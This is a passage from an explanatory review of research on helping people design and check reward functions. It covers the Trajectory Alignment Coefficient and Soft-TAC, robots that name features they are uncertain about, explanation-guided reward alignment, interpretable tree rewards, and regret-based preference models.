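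The test was not completely circular, because the score came from recorded trajectories while success depended on newly trained agents, and a reward function can rank old behaviour well yet train poor agents. The study shows that practitioners will use a good score, and that following it usually led to the better function in these pairs. It did not test how they would fare with a real expert, who may be inconsistent or overlook something. The researchers warn that the score could be misleading if the preferences misrepresent what the expert believes.

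People without the score had the same ranking and clips, so they could have worked out the answer, but only by calculating the returns of 12 trajectories under two reward functions and comparing the orders. One participant noted that doing this on paper would be hard and slow. The score mainly saved people this arithmetic, which is useful but different from explaining a reward function.

The published list of pairs also suggests that the task tested for one kind of fault. In all 12 pairs, the better function gives the lower reward for being hungry but not thirsty. In 11 of them, the worse function gives a positive reward for that state, the mistake that could keep an agent at the water in the earlier study. Anyone who noticed this pattern could choose correctly every time, which may be how three people did so without help. In eight of the 12 pairs, the worse option is also one of the same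 two poor reward functions, so participants had several chances to recognise them.

One of these two gives −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.2 for being hungry only, and 1 whenever the agent is not hungry. Agents trained on it averaged fewer than two steps without hunger. But staying at the water earns at most 0.2 a step, and a rough calculation suggests that walking three squares to the food and back earns more than 0.5. An agent following the best policy for this function would therefore eat, and the trained agents apparently failed to learn that policy. For such pairs, the "better" function is partly the one that is easier to learn from, which the TAC does not measure.

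### Votes on understanding and the cost of a ranking

At the end, participants voted for the condition that had most improved their understanding of the reward functions. Ten of the 11 chose one of the two conditions, out of three, that included the score. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because random voting would put ten or more votes there about 8 per cent of the time. All 11 said that one of these two conditions made the decision easiest, which is more convincing, but participants could find the decision easy without understanding the reward functions.

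Muslimani and colleagues could have tested understanding by asking participants to predict what an agent would do under each function, or to judge a new pair of functions after the score was removed. Without such a test, the votes may reflect only relief at having a number to go by. Participants seem more likely to have learned something from the plot, since it links the reward function to particular behaviour, but they chose almost perfectly in both conditions, so their choices could not reveal a difference.

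The recorded times also exclude the work of preparing the ranking, as the researchers acknowledge. Ranking 12 trajectories can take at least 29 comparisons, even with an efficient sorting method. The score saved people an average of 327 seconds over about four choices, so preparing the ranking would take longer than the time saved if an expert needed more than 11 seconds per comparison. The ranking would be more worthwhile on a project where designers test dozens of candidates against it. Muslimani and colleagues noted that the earlier participants had only chosen between finished functions, and in a 2026 study they turned to people who adjust the weights themselves.

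### Which trajectories to rank, and how many

To get a varied set, Muslimani and colleagues trained agents for different lengths of time and picked four trajectories with low success, four with medium and four with high. The number of steps without hunger ranged from 1 to 90, while the best policy averages about 96.

To check whether 12 trajectories were enough, they then calculated the TAC of 54 reward functions from small random sets of trajectories and from a set of 1,200, and measured how closely the two resulting rankings agreed. The table gives the average agreement over 50 random sets of each size.

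| Trajectories in the set | Agreement with the set of 1,200 (Kendall's tau) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.795 | 0.131 |
| 12 | 0.828 | 0.105 |
| 25 | 0.930 | 0.036 |
| 100 | 0.979 | 0.009 |
| 500 | 0.992 | 0.005 |

An agreement of 0.828 means that, ignoring ties, the small set would order about one in 12 pairs of reward functions differently from the large set. With 25 trajectories, the rate falls to about one in 29. A designer choosing between two similar candidates should therefore not rely on a small difference between scores based on 12 trajectories.

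The comparison also tests only the effect of the set's size. The researchers collected all 1,200 trajectories in the same way, so any behaviour their method never produced would be missing from the large set too. They used a single layout, with food and water in adjacent corners. Booth and colleagues had found that many reward functions that work in such layouts fail when food and water are farther apart. Muslimani and colleagues recommend collecting behaviour from agents trained on different reward functions, but their appendix describes agents that all trained on the task measure. Such agents vary in how well they do the intended task, but they may never show the behaviour that a faulty reward function would encourage.

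Results from a racing game were less encouraging. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) had a language model write ten reward functions in each round and used a version of the TAC to select five for training. A second model compared the trained agents, and its preferences were used to score the next round's candidates. The researchers later pooled 400 such preferences to test whether the score could predict which of two reward functions would produce the preferred agent. Its predictions were well above chance only when it used about 100 preferences or more. Their system had collected ten per round over four rounds, so they concluded that the selection step had probably contributed little.

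This doesn't contradict the result for 12 trajectories, because Muslimani and colleagues tested whether a small set gives nearly the same scores as a large one, while Ma and colleagues tested whether the scores predict the outcome of training. The racing preferences were also noisier. The model's preferences matched those of human judges 74 per cent of the time, while the judges agreed with one another 79 per cent of the time.

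Researchers who know the true reward function can use far larger sets of trajectories because people don't have to rank them. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues compute the TAC from 500 trajectories with the same starting state, which form 124,750 pairs, and use the true reward function to rank them. They consider the score a strong measure of alignment if the set is large and diverse enough. They prefer it to training an agent, which is resource-intensive in their tasks and shows only the behaviour that the reward function ranks highest.

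Even a large set may not cover what a trained agent will do. Skalse and colleagues object to evaluating any learned reward function on fixed data, because optimising the function leads the agent to new situations where the evaluation may no longer apply. For example, the cart's faulty weights would score a perfect 1 if the designer had not ranked any hasty shifts. The designer could train an agent on the leading candidate and add its behaviour to the ranking, but that would require some of the training time the score is supposed to save.

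## The same score for tuning a reward function by hand

When Muslimani and colleagues tested the agreement score in 2025, participants only had to choose between two finished reward functions. Designers more often start with a rough reward function and adjust its weights. In a 2026 study, Muslimani and colleagues at Sony AI asked 11 reinforcement learning practitioners to do this and showed the score to six of them.

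### Eight weights for a moon landing

The task was Lunar Lander, a standard simulation in which a spacecraft starts near the top of the screen and must land on a pad quickly and smoothly. Its reward function is a weighted sum of eight features. Four measure step-to-step changes in distance to the pad, speed, tilt and the number of legs touching the ground. The other four record whether a side engine is firing, whether the main engine is firing, whether the lander has crashed and whether it has landed safely.

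These features add up in different ways over a trajectory. The distance feature works like potential-based shaping, so if there is no discounting, a lander that drifts away from the pad and comes back gains nothing from it. Engine use counts at every step, and a crash or landing counts once.

Equal weights therefore fail. If every weight is +1, the agent earns reward for moving away from the pad, tilting and burning fuel, and a crash earns as much as a landing. Correcting the signs but keeping every weight at size 1 doesn't help much. A descent that fires the main engine on 100 steps loses 100 points and regains only a few by landing, so the agent does better to leave the engine off and crash. The default weights avoid this by making the penalty for a crash equal to the penalty for firing the main engine on 333 steps.

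The table compares the default weights with those of three participants. The success rate is the share of test flights in which a trained agent landed on the pad.

| | Default | P1, no score | P2, with score | P4, with score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in distance | −100 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Change in speed | −100 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Change in tilt | −100 | −1 | −0.1 | 0 |
| Change in leg contact | 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
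| Side engine | −0.03 | −0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Main engine | −0.3 | −0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Crash | −100 | −10 | −10 | 0 |
| Safe landing | 100 | 10 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Agreement score (TAC) | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| Success rate | 100% | 0% | 100% | 17% |

### Tuning with and without the score

Participants worked in an interactive notebook. They read about the task, reviewed a domain expert's judgements of which trajectory in a pair was better, and then adjusted the weights. After each change, the five people in the control group saw the returns of the trajectories in each pair. The other six saw the same returns and the TAC.

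People made the judgements (148 in the full set), whereas the 2025 study used a computed ranking. Human judgements are unusual in this field. Muslimani and colleagues list 11 papers from 2018 to 2025 on learning rewards from preferences that include no human experiments and generate the preferences from a known reward function.

The researchers then trained agents on each person's final weights, using five random seeds, and flew 125 test landings per reward function.

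| Average | With score (6 people) | Without score (5 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate (standard error) | 0.63 (0.18) | 0.20 (0.20) |
| TAC of the final weights | 0.68 | 0.52 |
| Weight changes | 44 | 50 |

People with the score also reported about 30 per cent less workload on the NASA-TLX questionnaire.

Individual success rates were close to all or nothing, which the averages don't show. Four of the five control participants produced agents that never landed on the pad, and the fifth produced one that landed 99 per cent of the time. In the group with the score, three participants produced agents that landed 99 or 100 per cent of the time, and the other three participants' agents landed 60, 17 and 0 per cent of the time.

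Tuning by hand can go badly. After 79 changes, one control participant's reward function gave 5 points for each step the side engine fired, 1 for each step the main engine fired, 20 for a crash and 100 for a safe landing. An agent could get more points by firing both engines for 17 steps than by landing safely.

### What groups of five and six can establish

The difference in success rates has a p-value of 0.042 on the one-sided test used, and about 0.08 on a two-sided test. A one-sided test is defensible, since few people would expect the score to make designers worse. But the result depends so heavily on individuals that it would no longer be close to significant if one more control participant had found weights that worked. If we count only whether a person's agents landed on the pad more than half the time, four of the six people with the score succeeded and one of the five without it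 did. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in the same direction about 18 per cent of the time.

The groups may also have differed from the start. On a scale from 1 to 7, people with the score rated their experience of reward design at 5.8 on average, and the control group rated theirs at 4.8. Muslimani and colleagues consider experience an unlikely explanation because this difference was not significant (p = 0.15), but with groups this small, only a very large difference would be likely to reach significance. The workload ratings may also differ because the two groups used the scale differently. In the 2025 study each person rated every condition, but here different people rated each one.

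The study is reasonable evidence that the score helps, since its result is in the same direction as the 2025 result, but it isn't enough to show by how much.

### Understanding the reward or climbing a number

People who saw the score may have done better because they learned how the weights affect behaviour. They may instead have kept any change that raised the score and reversed any that lowered it, ending with good weights they could not explain. The study did not test understanding, and its results fit both explanations.

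The number of changes isn't enough to tell whether participants were only trying to raise the score. The participant with the highest score, 0.81, made 89 changes, which suggests a patient effort to raise it. But P2 stopped after five changes with a score of only 0.62, when someone interested only in the score would probably have continued. P2 may simply have known what a lander needs.

The distinction matters because the score is an imperfect guide. Across all 11 participants, higher scores tended to go with higher success rates (a rank correlation of about 0.65), and the three lowest scorers' agents never landed on the pad. But the score helped little in the middle of the range. P1 and P2 chose the same weights for distance, leg contact, crashing and landing, yet moving from P2's weights to P1's would have raised the score from 0.62 to 0.68 and cut the success rate from 100 per cent to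 zero. The engine penalties are a likely cause, because P1's weights penalise 100 steps of main engine use as much as a crash, but nobody has tested this. A designer who followed the score would have accepted the change, while one who understood how engine penalties accumulate could have spotted the danger.

P4's result has a simpler explanation. P4 rewarded only a safe landing. In the standard version of the task, a lander that comes to rest earns 100 points whether or not it is on the pad, according to the documentation for Gymnasium's *Lunar Lander*. If the study's safe-landing feature works the same way, P4's agent got no extra reward for landing on the pad.

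A perfect score can also be misleading. In *Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment*, Wang, Ou and colleagues built reward functions of known quality for a grid puzzle and a simulated running robot. The TAC was 1 for the true reward function, but also for versions that added a bonus for an irrelevant second goal, even when the bonus was large enough to divert the agent substantially. A designer tuning for a higher TAC would have had no reason to remove the bonus. Their own measure, which checks a longer ranking of policies, fell from 0.98 to 0.48 in the puzzle when the bonus was large. The TAC stayed at 1 partly because every comparison paired a well-trained agent with a half-trained one, and neither had been trained to pursue the bonus.

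Psychologists have long measured performance and understanding separately. Berry and Broadbent (1984), in *On the Relationship between Task Performance and Associated Verbalizable Knowledge*, had people do a task and then answer a written questionnaire about it. The prediction test that the 2025 study lacked would also work here, with the score hidden. Participants could also retune the weights for a new aim, such as saving fuel. People who had learned how the weights work should do this better than the control group, while people who had only followed the score should not.

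Another version of the experiment could replace the feature names with letters for some participants. If people tuning "weight A" and "weight B" did as well as people who could read the names, the score would account for nearly all of the participants' success.

### Soft-TAC, a score that a computer can climb

Muslimani and colleagues concluded that tuning by hand is laborious even with the score, so they automated it. The obstacle is that the TAC moves in jumps. A small change to a weight usually leaves every pair in the same order, so the score stays the same and gives training no direction. Soft-TAC replaces the jumps with a smooth curve:

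Soft-TAC = (1/N) Σ y · tanh(α[G(τᵢ) − G(τⱼ)])

N is the number of comparisons, and y is 1 if the person preferred trajectory τᵢ and −1 if they preferred τⱼ. The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1, and α sets how steeply. Training adjusts the weights to minimize the loss, 1 − Soft-TAC.

The usual alternative is the cross-entropy loss, which fits the Bradley-Terry model to people's choices. The example of the warehouse cart, with its faulty weights of +1 and −5, shows that the two methods treat mistakes very differently. "Pull" means how strongly a pair pushes training to change the difference in returns, with α = 1.

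| Designer's preference | Difference in return | Term in Soft-TAC | Pull under Soft-TAC | Pull under cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful over parked | 8 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Careful over hasty | −2 | −0.96 | 0.07 | 0.88 |
| Parked over hasty | −10 | −1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

Cross-entropy pulls hardest on the pair that the current weights get most wrong, while Soft-TAC barely pulls on that pair. Soft-TAC's weak pull is useful if the designer pressed the wrong button, but harmful if the comparison is a serious complaint, as it is here. The outcome also depends on the size of the weights, although the TAC itself does not. If training started from +0.1 and −0.5, the last difference would be −1 and its pull under Soft-TAC would be 0.42.

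The main theorem is that, as α grows without limit, the loss reaches zero exactly when the reward function puts every pair in the person's order. This holds if there are no ties and some setting of the model can satisfy every comparison. A further theorem guarantees that wrong labels don't change which reward function is best, provided they are not too common for any pair (less than half, if there are only two possible answers), whereas cross-entropy has no such guarantee.

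α was 1 in the experiments. For a linear reward function, multiplying every weight by ten has the same effect as multiplying α by ten, so the choice of α matters less than it might seem. The assumption that some setting satisfies every comparison is harder to defend. In ten training runs on the 148 Lunar Lander judgements, the learned functions scored between 0.81 and 0.88, so each put roughly 6 to 10 per cent of the pairs in the wrong order. Either no set of eight weights fits all the judgements or training failed to find one.

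### How the learned rewards performed

| Task and measure | Soft-TAC | Cross-entropy | Default reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar Lander, success rate | 70% | 50% | 100% |
| Fast driving, lap time in seconds | 270.7 | 277.7 | 276.0 |
| Fast driving, incomplete laps | 1.2 | 11.0 | 5.0 |
| Aggressive driving, collisions | 24.1 | 19.0 | 9.3 |
| Timid driving, collisions | 1.0 | 2.5 | 4.4 |

In Lunar Lander, the difference between Soft-TAC and cross-entropy was not significant, and the default reward beat both despite its much lower TAC of 0.62. The default may be easier to learn from. The expert may also have cared about things the success rate doesn't measure, such as a smooth descent.

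The researchers also trained neural-network reward models for two simulated robots, using a separate set of preferences from each participant. Soft-TAC gave better results for six of seven people (p = 0.055) with Reacher, an arm that has to touch a target, and for three of six with Hopper, a one-legged robot.

The clearest gains came in the racing game Gran Turismo 7. For fast driving, the researchers labelled 1,429 pairs automatically by lap time and learned a single weight, on progress along the track. Soft-TAC set this weight between about 4 and 8, compared with about 0.5 under cross-entropy and 1 by default. Under cross-entropy, the pairs that the model got wrong pulled the weight down until their effect balanced that of the other pairs. Soft-TAC was seven seconds faster than cross-entropy, a significant difference, and also had the fastest laps on a track that the comparisons had not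 covered.

Domain experts ranked small groups of races by driving style, from most aggressive to most timid, which gave 118 pairs. Training then set the weights on overtaking and collisions. The resulting agents drove very differently, though the researchers exaggerated the contrast by picking the most aggressive or most timid version of each agent for the final test. The differences in collisions between the Soft-TAC and cross-entropy agents could be due to chance.

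An optimiser with no understanding of landing reached 70 per cent by raising Soft-TAC, a smooth version of the score, compared with 63 per cent for the human tuners who could see the score. The tuners' success is therefore no evidence that they understood the reward function.

### What the designer no longer sees

Someone who tunes by hand sees how each change affects the returns. Automated training gives the designer only the finished weights, and a list of eight weights is harder to interpret than it looks. In the Lunar Lander runs, the weight on tilt ranged from −18 to slightly above zero. The best-scoring function (0.88) rewarded the agent for firing the main engine, while others that scored 0.84 penalised it. A designer who read only one of these lists could confidently draw a conclusion about fuel that the next run would contradict.

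The final score can mislead a designer who doesn't also read the weights. In fast driving, the Soft-TAC and cross-entropy functions scored 0.97 and 0.965, a gap that few designers would investigate, yet their agents' lap times differed by seven seconds. The timid reward functions scored about −0.27, meaning that they put most of the experts' pairs in the wrong order. A designer who went by the score would have discarded them, but the agents trained on them did drive timidly. One likely reason for the low score is that training could change only two weights and could not make either negative.

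The designer still has to choose the features, and automation may make a missing one harder to notice. Someone who tries many weights by hand and still can't get a particular pair of trajectories ranked correctly has reason to suspect that a feature is missing. Muslimani and colleagues leave open whether the TAC could help practitioners find missing features. With the neural networks used for Reacher and Hopper, designers don't even have a list of feature weights to inspect.

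## Explaining a reward function that a robot has learned

Someone who teaches a robot by guiding its arm, or by choosing between its movements, may not know which of their preferences it has learned. If the robot showed them the whole learned reward function, they would have to find the mistakes themselves. In two papers from 2026, Helena Merker, Nick Walker and Andreea Bobu of MIT tested a more selective explanation, in which the robot names the feature that the person's teaching has not yet determined and asks for help with it.

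### How the software finds an undetermined feature

*Robots That Know What to Ask* gives the example of a person showing a robot how to carry coffee across a cluttered table. The person concentrates on keeping the cup upright, so the arm passes a laptop at a different distance each time. The person may still care about the laptop, but standard learning methods treat the variation as indifference and give the laptop a low weight.

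The researchers represent these two possibilities with separate numbers. In their model, the probability that a person demonstrates trajectory τ is

P(τ) ∝ exp[Σ βᵢwᵢφᵢ(τ)]

where φᵢ(τ) is the trajectory's total for feature i, wᵢ is the weight the person puts on that feature, and βᵢ is how carefully they attended to it. Demonstrations carry information only about the product of βᵢ and wᵢ. If the person paid no attention to the laptop, its β is 0, and a weight of 0 would produce the same demonstrations as a weight of 100.

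The software looks for neglected features in three steps:

1. It measures how much each feature varies from one demonstration to the next.
2. It simulates demonstrators who attend to every possible combination of features, and records how much each feature varies when they attend to it and when they don't.
3. It uses Bayes' rule to find the set of neglected features that best explains the real variation.

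Suppose the designer of the warehouse cart steers it by hand for ten shifts, and the cart's distance from people varies a lot. If variation that large occurs in 5 per cent of simulations where the driver watches the distance and 40 per cent of those where the driver ignores it, the variation is evidence, by a factor of eight, that the designer ignored the distance. The simulations are necessary because an amount of variation that is large for one feature, such as the tilt of a cup, may be normal for another.

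A language model can first remove features that are unlikely to matter, such as the distance to a fork, so that the robot doesn't ask about them. The explanation is a fixed phrase, "I am uncertain how to handle", followed by the name of the feature. The robot then requests demonstrations that focus on that feature.

The robot does not first ask whether the person cares about the feature, though the researchers suggest adding that question. The method could also miss some gaps when the training set-up keeps a feature almost constant, because the software may mistake the lack of variation for careful demonstration.

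### A robot arm, a mug and three kinds of request

Twelve people with moderate experience of robots guided a real robot arm as it carried a mug. The researchers asked them to avoid tilting the mug, carry it low over the table, and keep it away from the laptop and any people. Each person worked under three conditions. In the unguided condition, the robot only asked for demonstrations. In the rollout condition, it first moved the mug the way its current reward function favoured. In the explanation condition, it named the undetermined feature.

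In each condition, participants gave three demonstrations when the distance from people was undetermined and three when the distance from the laptop was undetermined. The researchers added these to a fixed starting set and learned a reward function from the combined set. They then used the true reward function to score the trajectories that the learned function ranked highest.

| Condition | Change in recovered reward | Workload, from 0 to 100 | People who preferred it |
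|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided | −0.018 | 28.1 | 2 |
| Rollout | −0.016 | 28.3 | 5 |
| Explanation | +0.021 | 25.6 | 5 |

A change of 1 would cover the whole range between the worst and best test trajectories, so the improvement with explanations was about 2 per cent of that range. Explanations did significantly better than either alternative (p < 0.001), as the researchers had predicted. The rollout did no better than an unguided request (p = 0.966), and in both of those conditions the extra demonstrations made the reward function slightly worse.

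The results did not support the other two hypotheses. Explanations did not significantly reduce workload (p = 0.48), and people did not prefer them (p = 0.616). Some participants liked the rollout because it gave them a concrete path to correct. One described making the "smallest perturbation to an existing trajectory".

Most of the gain in reward depended on how the software used the demonstrations. After an explanation, it assumed that people had attended mainly to the named feature, so it learned about that feature from the new demonstrations and about the others from the original ones. Without this adjustment, the same demonstrations changed the recovered reward by −0.017, about the same as in the other conditions. When the researchers applied the adjustment to all three conditions, the remaining advantage of explanations was not significant. The explanation is still useful because it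 justifies the assumption, which would otherwise be a guess.

After an explanation, nearly all participants said they had emphasised the feature it named, whereas after a rollout they often misidentified the problem. However, they were also less careful about the other features after an explanation. When the robot named the distance from people, the spread in participants' distances from the laptop was more than three times as large as in the unguided condition.

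Naming a feature doesn't tell people what the robot has got wrong. When the robot named the distance from the laptop, some participants kept the mug as far away as possible. Others demonstrated a safe working distance and held the mug closer to the laptop than participants did in the other conditions. The researchers suggest pairing the feature's name with a picture of the intended behaviour.

Two choices made the test easier than real teaching. The explanation always named the right feature, and the researchers reminded participants of all four objectives before each condition. The study therefore shows how a correct explanation affects people who already know their objectives. A wrong explanation could make people less careful about the feature that most needs their attention.

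### Separating better questions from explanations

In *Asking Smarter Questions*, the robot shows a person two trajectories, and the person picks the better one. The researchers tested two improvements: choosing better pairs and adding an explanation that names the undetermined feature.

The standard method estimates all the weights from earlier demonstrations, then picks the pair for which an answer should reduce uncertainty the most. But if the demonstrations neglected a feature, the estimate of its weight may be wrong, and the robot uses its first questions to correct the error. The new method edits the estimates before the robot asks anything. It keeps those for well-demonstrated features, erases those for neglected features, and sets those for irrelevant features close to zero. The most informative pairs are then usually those whose two options differ in a neglected feature.

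Suppose the cart gets 1 for each parcel, and the penalty for a bump is equally likely to be 5 or 8. Asking a person to compare two shifts without bumps would give no information about the penalty, because the answer would be the same for either value. If the person instead compared the careful shift with the hasty one and answered without error, the answer would identify the penalty, because a different shift scores higher under each value.

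Another 12 people compared simulated trajectories on a screen. Each person worked in four conditions, with or without the better questions and with or without explanations. In each condition, they answered ten questions when the distance from the laptop was undetermined and ten when the distance from people was undetermined.

| Outcome | Effect of better questions | Effect of explanations |
|---|---|---|
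| Recovered reward | Higher (p < 0.001) | Higher (p < 0.001) |
| Ease of answering | Not significant (p = 0.166) | Easier (p = 0.002) |
| Understanding the purpose of the questions | Not significant (p = 0.382) | Better (p = 0.026) |
| Feeling that the questions covered what mattered | Not significant (p = 0.323) | Not significant (p = 0.113) |
| Workload | Not significant (p = 0.985) | Lower (p = 0.002) |

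Better questions alone and explanations alone improved the recovered reward by similar amounts. Together they improved it by more than the sum of their separate effects (p = 0.002). Explanations also reduced average workload from about 25 to 17 out of 100. However, participants showed no significant preference when they ranked the four conditions (p = 0.231).

Better questions led to a better reward function but did not significantly change any of the ratings. People's impressions of a teaching session may therefore be a poor measure of how much the robot learned.

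The effect of explanations is harder to interpret because, when the robot names a feature, the software also assumes that the person's answers depend only on that feature. None of the four conditions separates the effect of this assumption from the effect of the explanation on people. In the mug study, a similar assumption accounted for most of the gain.

In the researchers' simulations with one undetermined feature, explanations with this narrow focus helped at first, but the recovered reward then declined as the questions continued. When the robot chose questions by the standard method, explanations eventually led to worse results than no explanations. Answers about the named feature alone don't show how to balance it against the others. The method also limits the length of the weight vector to 1, so if the weight on the laptop grows to 0.8, the other weights together can have a length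 of at most 0.6 (0.8² + 0.6² = 1).

Some participants noticed the same problem. One wasn't "sure how much to prioritize" the named feature over the others. The researchers suggest widening the focus as the robot learns, but they haven't tested this with people. The user study stopped after ten questions per task, so it can't show whether answers from real people would lead to the same decline.

As in the mug study, participants knew all four objectives and the software had the correct list of neglected features. In some simulations, the software had to work out the list and wrongly included a feature that had been demonstrated well, so it discarded a good estimate and started at a disadvantage.

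The researchers also compared workload in the explanation conditions of the two studies. Comparing trajectories was much less physically demanding than guiding the arm (3.8 against 31.7, p = 0.002). Overall workload was also lower for comparing trajectories (17.4 against 24.2), but this difference was not significant. It shrank to 2.6 points when the physical scale was left out. The two groups consisted of different people, and only the group that guided the arm handled a robot.

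### Questions that show what the robot has learned

*Here's What I've Learned* (Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey, 2021) tested whether people knew what a robot had learned, which neither of the 2026 studies did. The robot conveyed what it had learned through the questions it chose to ask. These questions also gathered information, unlike demonstrations that a robot chooses only to teach people.

Habibian and colleagues' method for choosing a robot's questions balances information for the robot against clarity for the person. In their example, a robot has learned where to stack dishes but not how high to carry them. An efficient question might ask the person to compare a low path that stacks the dishes with a high path that doesn't. The answer would tell the robot about height, but the person might conclude that the robot was also confused about stacking. If both paths stack the dishes and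 differ only in height, the person can see what the robot is still uncertain about.

In one experiment, ten people taught a robot arm to sort cups. The arm had to learn which cup to pick up, which shelf to use, and whether to put the cup at the front or back. The researchers secretly prevented the arm from learning which cup to pick up. After 12 questions, participants rated how well it had learned each preference.

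When the robot had asked only the most informative questions, people were unsure whether it had learned each of the three preferences, including the two it had learned. With the balanced questions, they correctly recognised what it had and hadn't learned (p < 0.001). In a separate study, ten other people thought the robot's final behaviour matched their wishes about equally well with either method (p = 0.233). The samples were small, but the cup experiment measured feature understanding directly, unlike the 2026 studies.

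### Approving or rejecting the robot's reasons

A robot can only report a gap that its software detects. Looking for variation may miss the gap when two features always occur together, because the person may handle both consistently. *Explanation-Guided Reward Alignment* (Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2023) addresses this problem by having a person check the reasons behind the learned reward.

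In their example, a self-driving car learns from recordings in which the driver stops for a pedestrian walking two dogs. The recordings never show a dog alone. Four reward functions fit them equally well:

| The car should stop for | Pedestrian with dogs (recorded) | Dog alone | Plastic bag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians | Stops | Drives on | Drives on |
| Pedestrians accompanied by dogs | Stops | Drives on | Drives on |
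| Pedestrians or dogs (intended) | Stops | Stops | Drives on |
| Any object | Stops | Stops | Stops |

In the recorded situation, the car stops under all of these rules, so watching it would not show which one it has learned. Instead, the software reports the reward in that situation and how much each feature contributed to it. If the car has learned the second rule, the explanation shows a low weight for dogs as such. A person who sees this can predict that the car may not stop for a stray dog, without having to think of that case in advance.

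The person rejects the explanation, and the software offers another from a different reward function that fits the recordings. If the new explanation comes from the third rule, the person marks it as the better of the two. The software then favours reward functions whose explanations are closer to the preferred one, and repeats the process until an explanation passes every test. In an idealised case with randomly generated explanations, each choice halves the remaining possibilities on average, so seven choices would eliminate about 99 per cent of them. The experiments used 64 choices for linear reward functions and 256 for neural networks.

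Mahmud and colleagues tested the method in five simulated tasks. In the dog task, the average reward was −4.19 when the software learned from ranked trajectories alone and −2.01 when it also used choices between explanations, close to the best possible score of −2.00. When the explanations were saliency maps, however, the average fell to −15.6, far worse than with no explanations. The maps showed how strongly dogs affected the reward but not whether the effect was positive or negative, so approving a map could not rule out a reward function with the wrong sign.

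These experiments had no human participants. A real tester would have to read the contributions correctly and recognise a bad reason, which may be difficult. In the tank game, only 8 of the 62 people who saw reward bars noticed that the agent wrongly expected to harm its friends. People have less to do with the 2026 method because the software finds the problem for them, but it may miss a mistake like the one about dogs.

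### Learning a reward function that people can read

Researchers can also make a learned reward function easier to check by restricting it to a decision tree whose endpoints are rewards. Bewley and Lecue (2021), in *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, learned such trees from both human and synthetic feedback. Bewley, Lawry and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Learning with Trees*, used synthetic preferences in three simulated aircraft tasks. Agents trained on trees with about 20 endpoints fell short of an agent trained on the true reward by between 4 and 12 per cent of its lead over a random agent, compared with at most about 1 per cent for neural networks. Kalra and Brown (2023), in *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?*, could see a fault in a tree before training an agent on it.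 The agent had to balance a pole on a cart without leaving a stretch of track, but the tree rewarded an upright pole and largely ignored the cart's position. In ordinary tests the agent did as well as one trained on the true reward, but when it started at the edge of the permitted track, it scored about 8 out of 200, compared with 172 for the true reward. A neural network learned the same fault, but the fault was not visible in the network. The trees fell further behind neural networks in Atari games, where they had to work from screen images. With the highest and lowest quarters of results excluded, agents trained on the most readable form of the tree averaged at most 17 points in Breakout and 64 in Beam Rider, compared with 49 and 255 for a neural network. Deeper trees were also harder to read, and neither Kalra and Brown nor Bewley and colleagues tested whether people outside their teams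 could find the faults.

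## Interfaces for people who set the objective through comparisons or dialogue

Many people set an agent's objective by judging or discussing examples of behaviour. Software fits a reward model to their answers, and they never see the reward function. The interface still affects the objective, because it determines which examples people see, what question they answer and what they know when they answer. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, for example, some participants read which feature the robot was unsure about before they answered its questions. Other researchers have tried to bring people's choices closer to what the learning algorithm assumes, to let people compare whole groups of behaviours, and to use a language model to ask people for their reasons.

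### Partial return and regret

Someone who prefers one short clip to another may be comparing what happened in the clips or how well the agent acted. The Bradley-Terry model, as most researchers use it, assumes that people compare partial return, the total reward within each clip. The main alternative is regret, which measures how much the agent lost by acting less than perfectly. When every action has a certain outcome, the regret of a clip σ is

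regret(σ) = V*(start) − [G(σ) + V*(end)]

Here G(σ) is the partial return, and V* is the highest return the agent could still earn from a given state. A clip of perfect play has a regret of 0.

Suppose the warehouse cart earns a reward of 1 per parcel delivered and could deliver 8 more before its shift ends. In clip A, it delivers one parcel to a distant desk, which leaves time for only 5 more. In clip B, it delivers nothing, but loads up for an efficient round, so it can still deliver all 8.

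| Clip | Partial return | Best return still possible | Regret | Chance of being preferred, by partial return | Chance of being preferred, by regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 5 | 8 − (1 + 5) = 2 | 73% | 12% |
| B | 0 | 8 | 8 − (0 + 8) = 0 | 27% | 88% |

A designer who judges by regret will probably choose B. Software based on partial return will count this choice as evidence against delivering parcels and lower the reward weight for deliveries.

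*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) introduced the regret model, which described people's choices better than partial return did. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) gives an example of two clips with the same partial return, −2. The partial return model predicts that people will have no preference between them, but the regret model predicts that they will prefer one, and the researchers suspect that most readers would prefer that one too.

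### Showing a number, training people or rewording the question

Most researchers respond to such a mismatch by changing the algorithm. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried to change the answers instead. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains an agent on a reward model learned from people's judgements.)

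Participants learned a game in which a van loses 1 point for each move on ordinary road and 2 on brick. It gains 1 for a coin and 50 for reaching its destination, and loses 50 for hitting a sheep. Participants then compared clips of up to three moves. Because the researchers had taught everyone the same reward function, they could work out which clip people should prefer under each account, but the learning algorithm received only the choices.

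In one experiment, the interface displayed each clip's partial return or regret but didn't tell people to use it. This is only a proof of concept, because calculating these numbers requires the true reward function. In another experiment, people learned to work out either partial return or regret themselves and practised on 18 pairs of clips, 12 of them with feedback. In a follow-up, people received the same training but then judged clips from a new space-themed game with different rewards. The simplest intervention changed only the question. The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?", while others answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" (for partial return) or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" (for regret).

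The table shows how often people's choices matched the account the researchers were encouraging, first in the control group and then with the intervention.

| Intervention | People per group | Partial return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the number | 39 to 43 | 49% → 75% | 56% → 76% |
| Training, same game | 10 | 54% → 76% | 69% → 75% |
| Training, new game | 10 | 60% → 86% | 73% → 73% |
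| Rewording the question | 9 | 55% → 65% | 70% → 69% |

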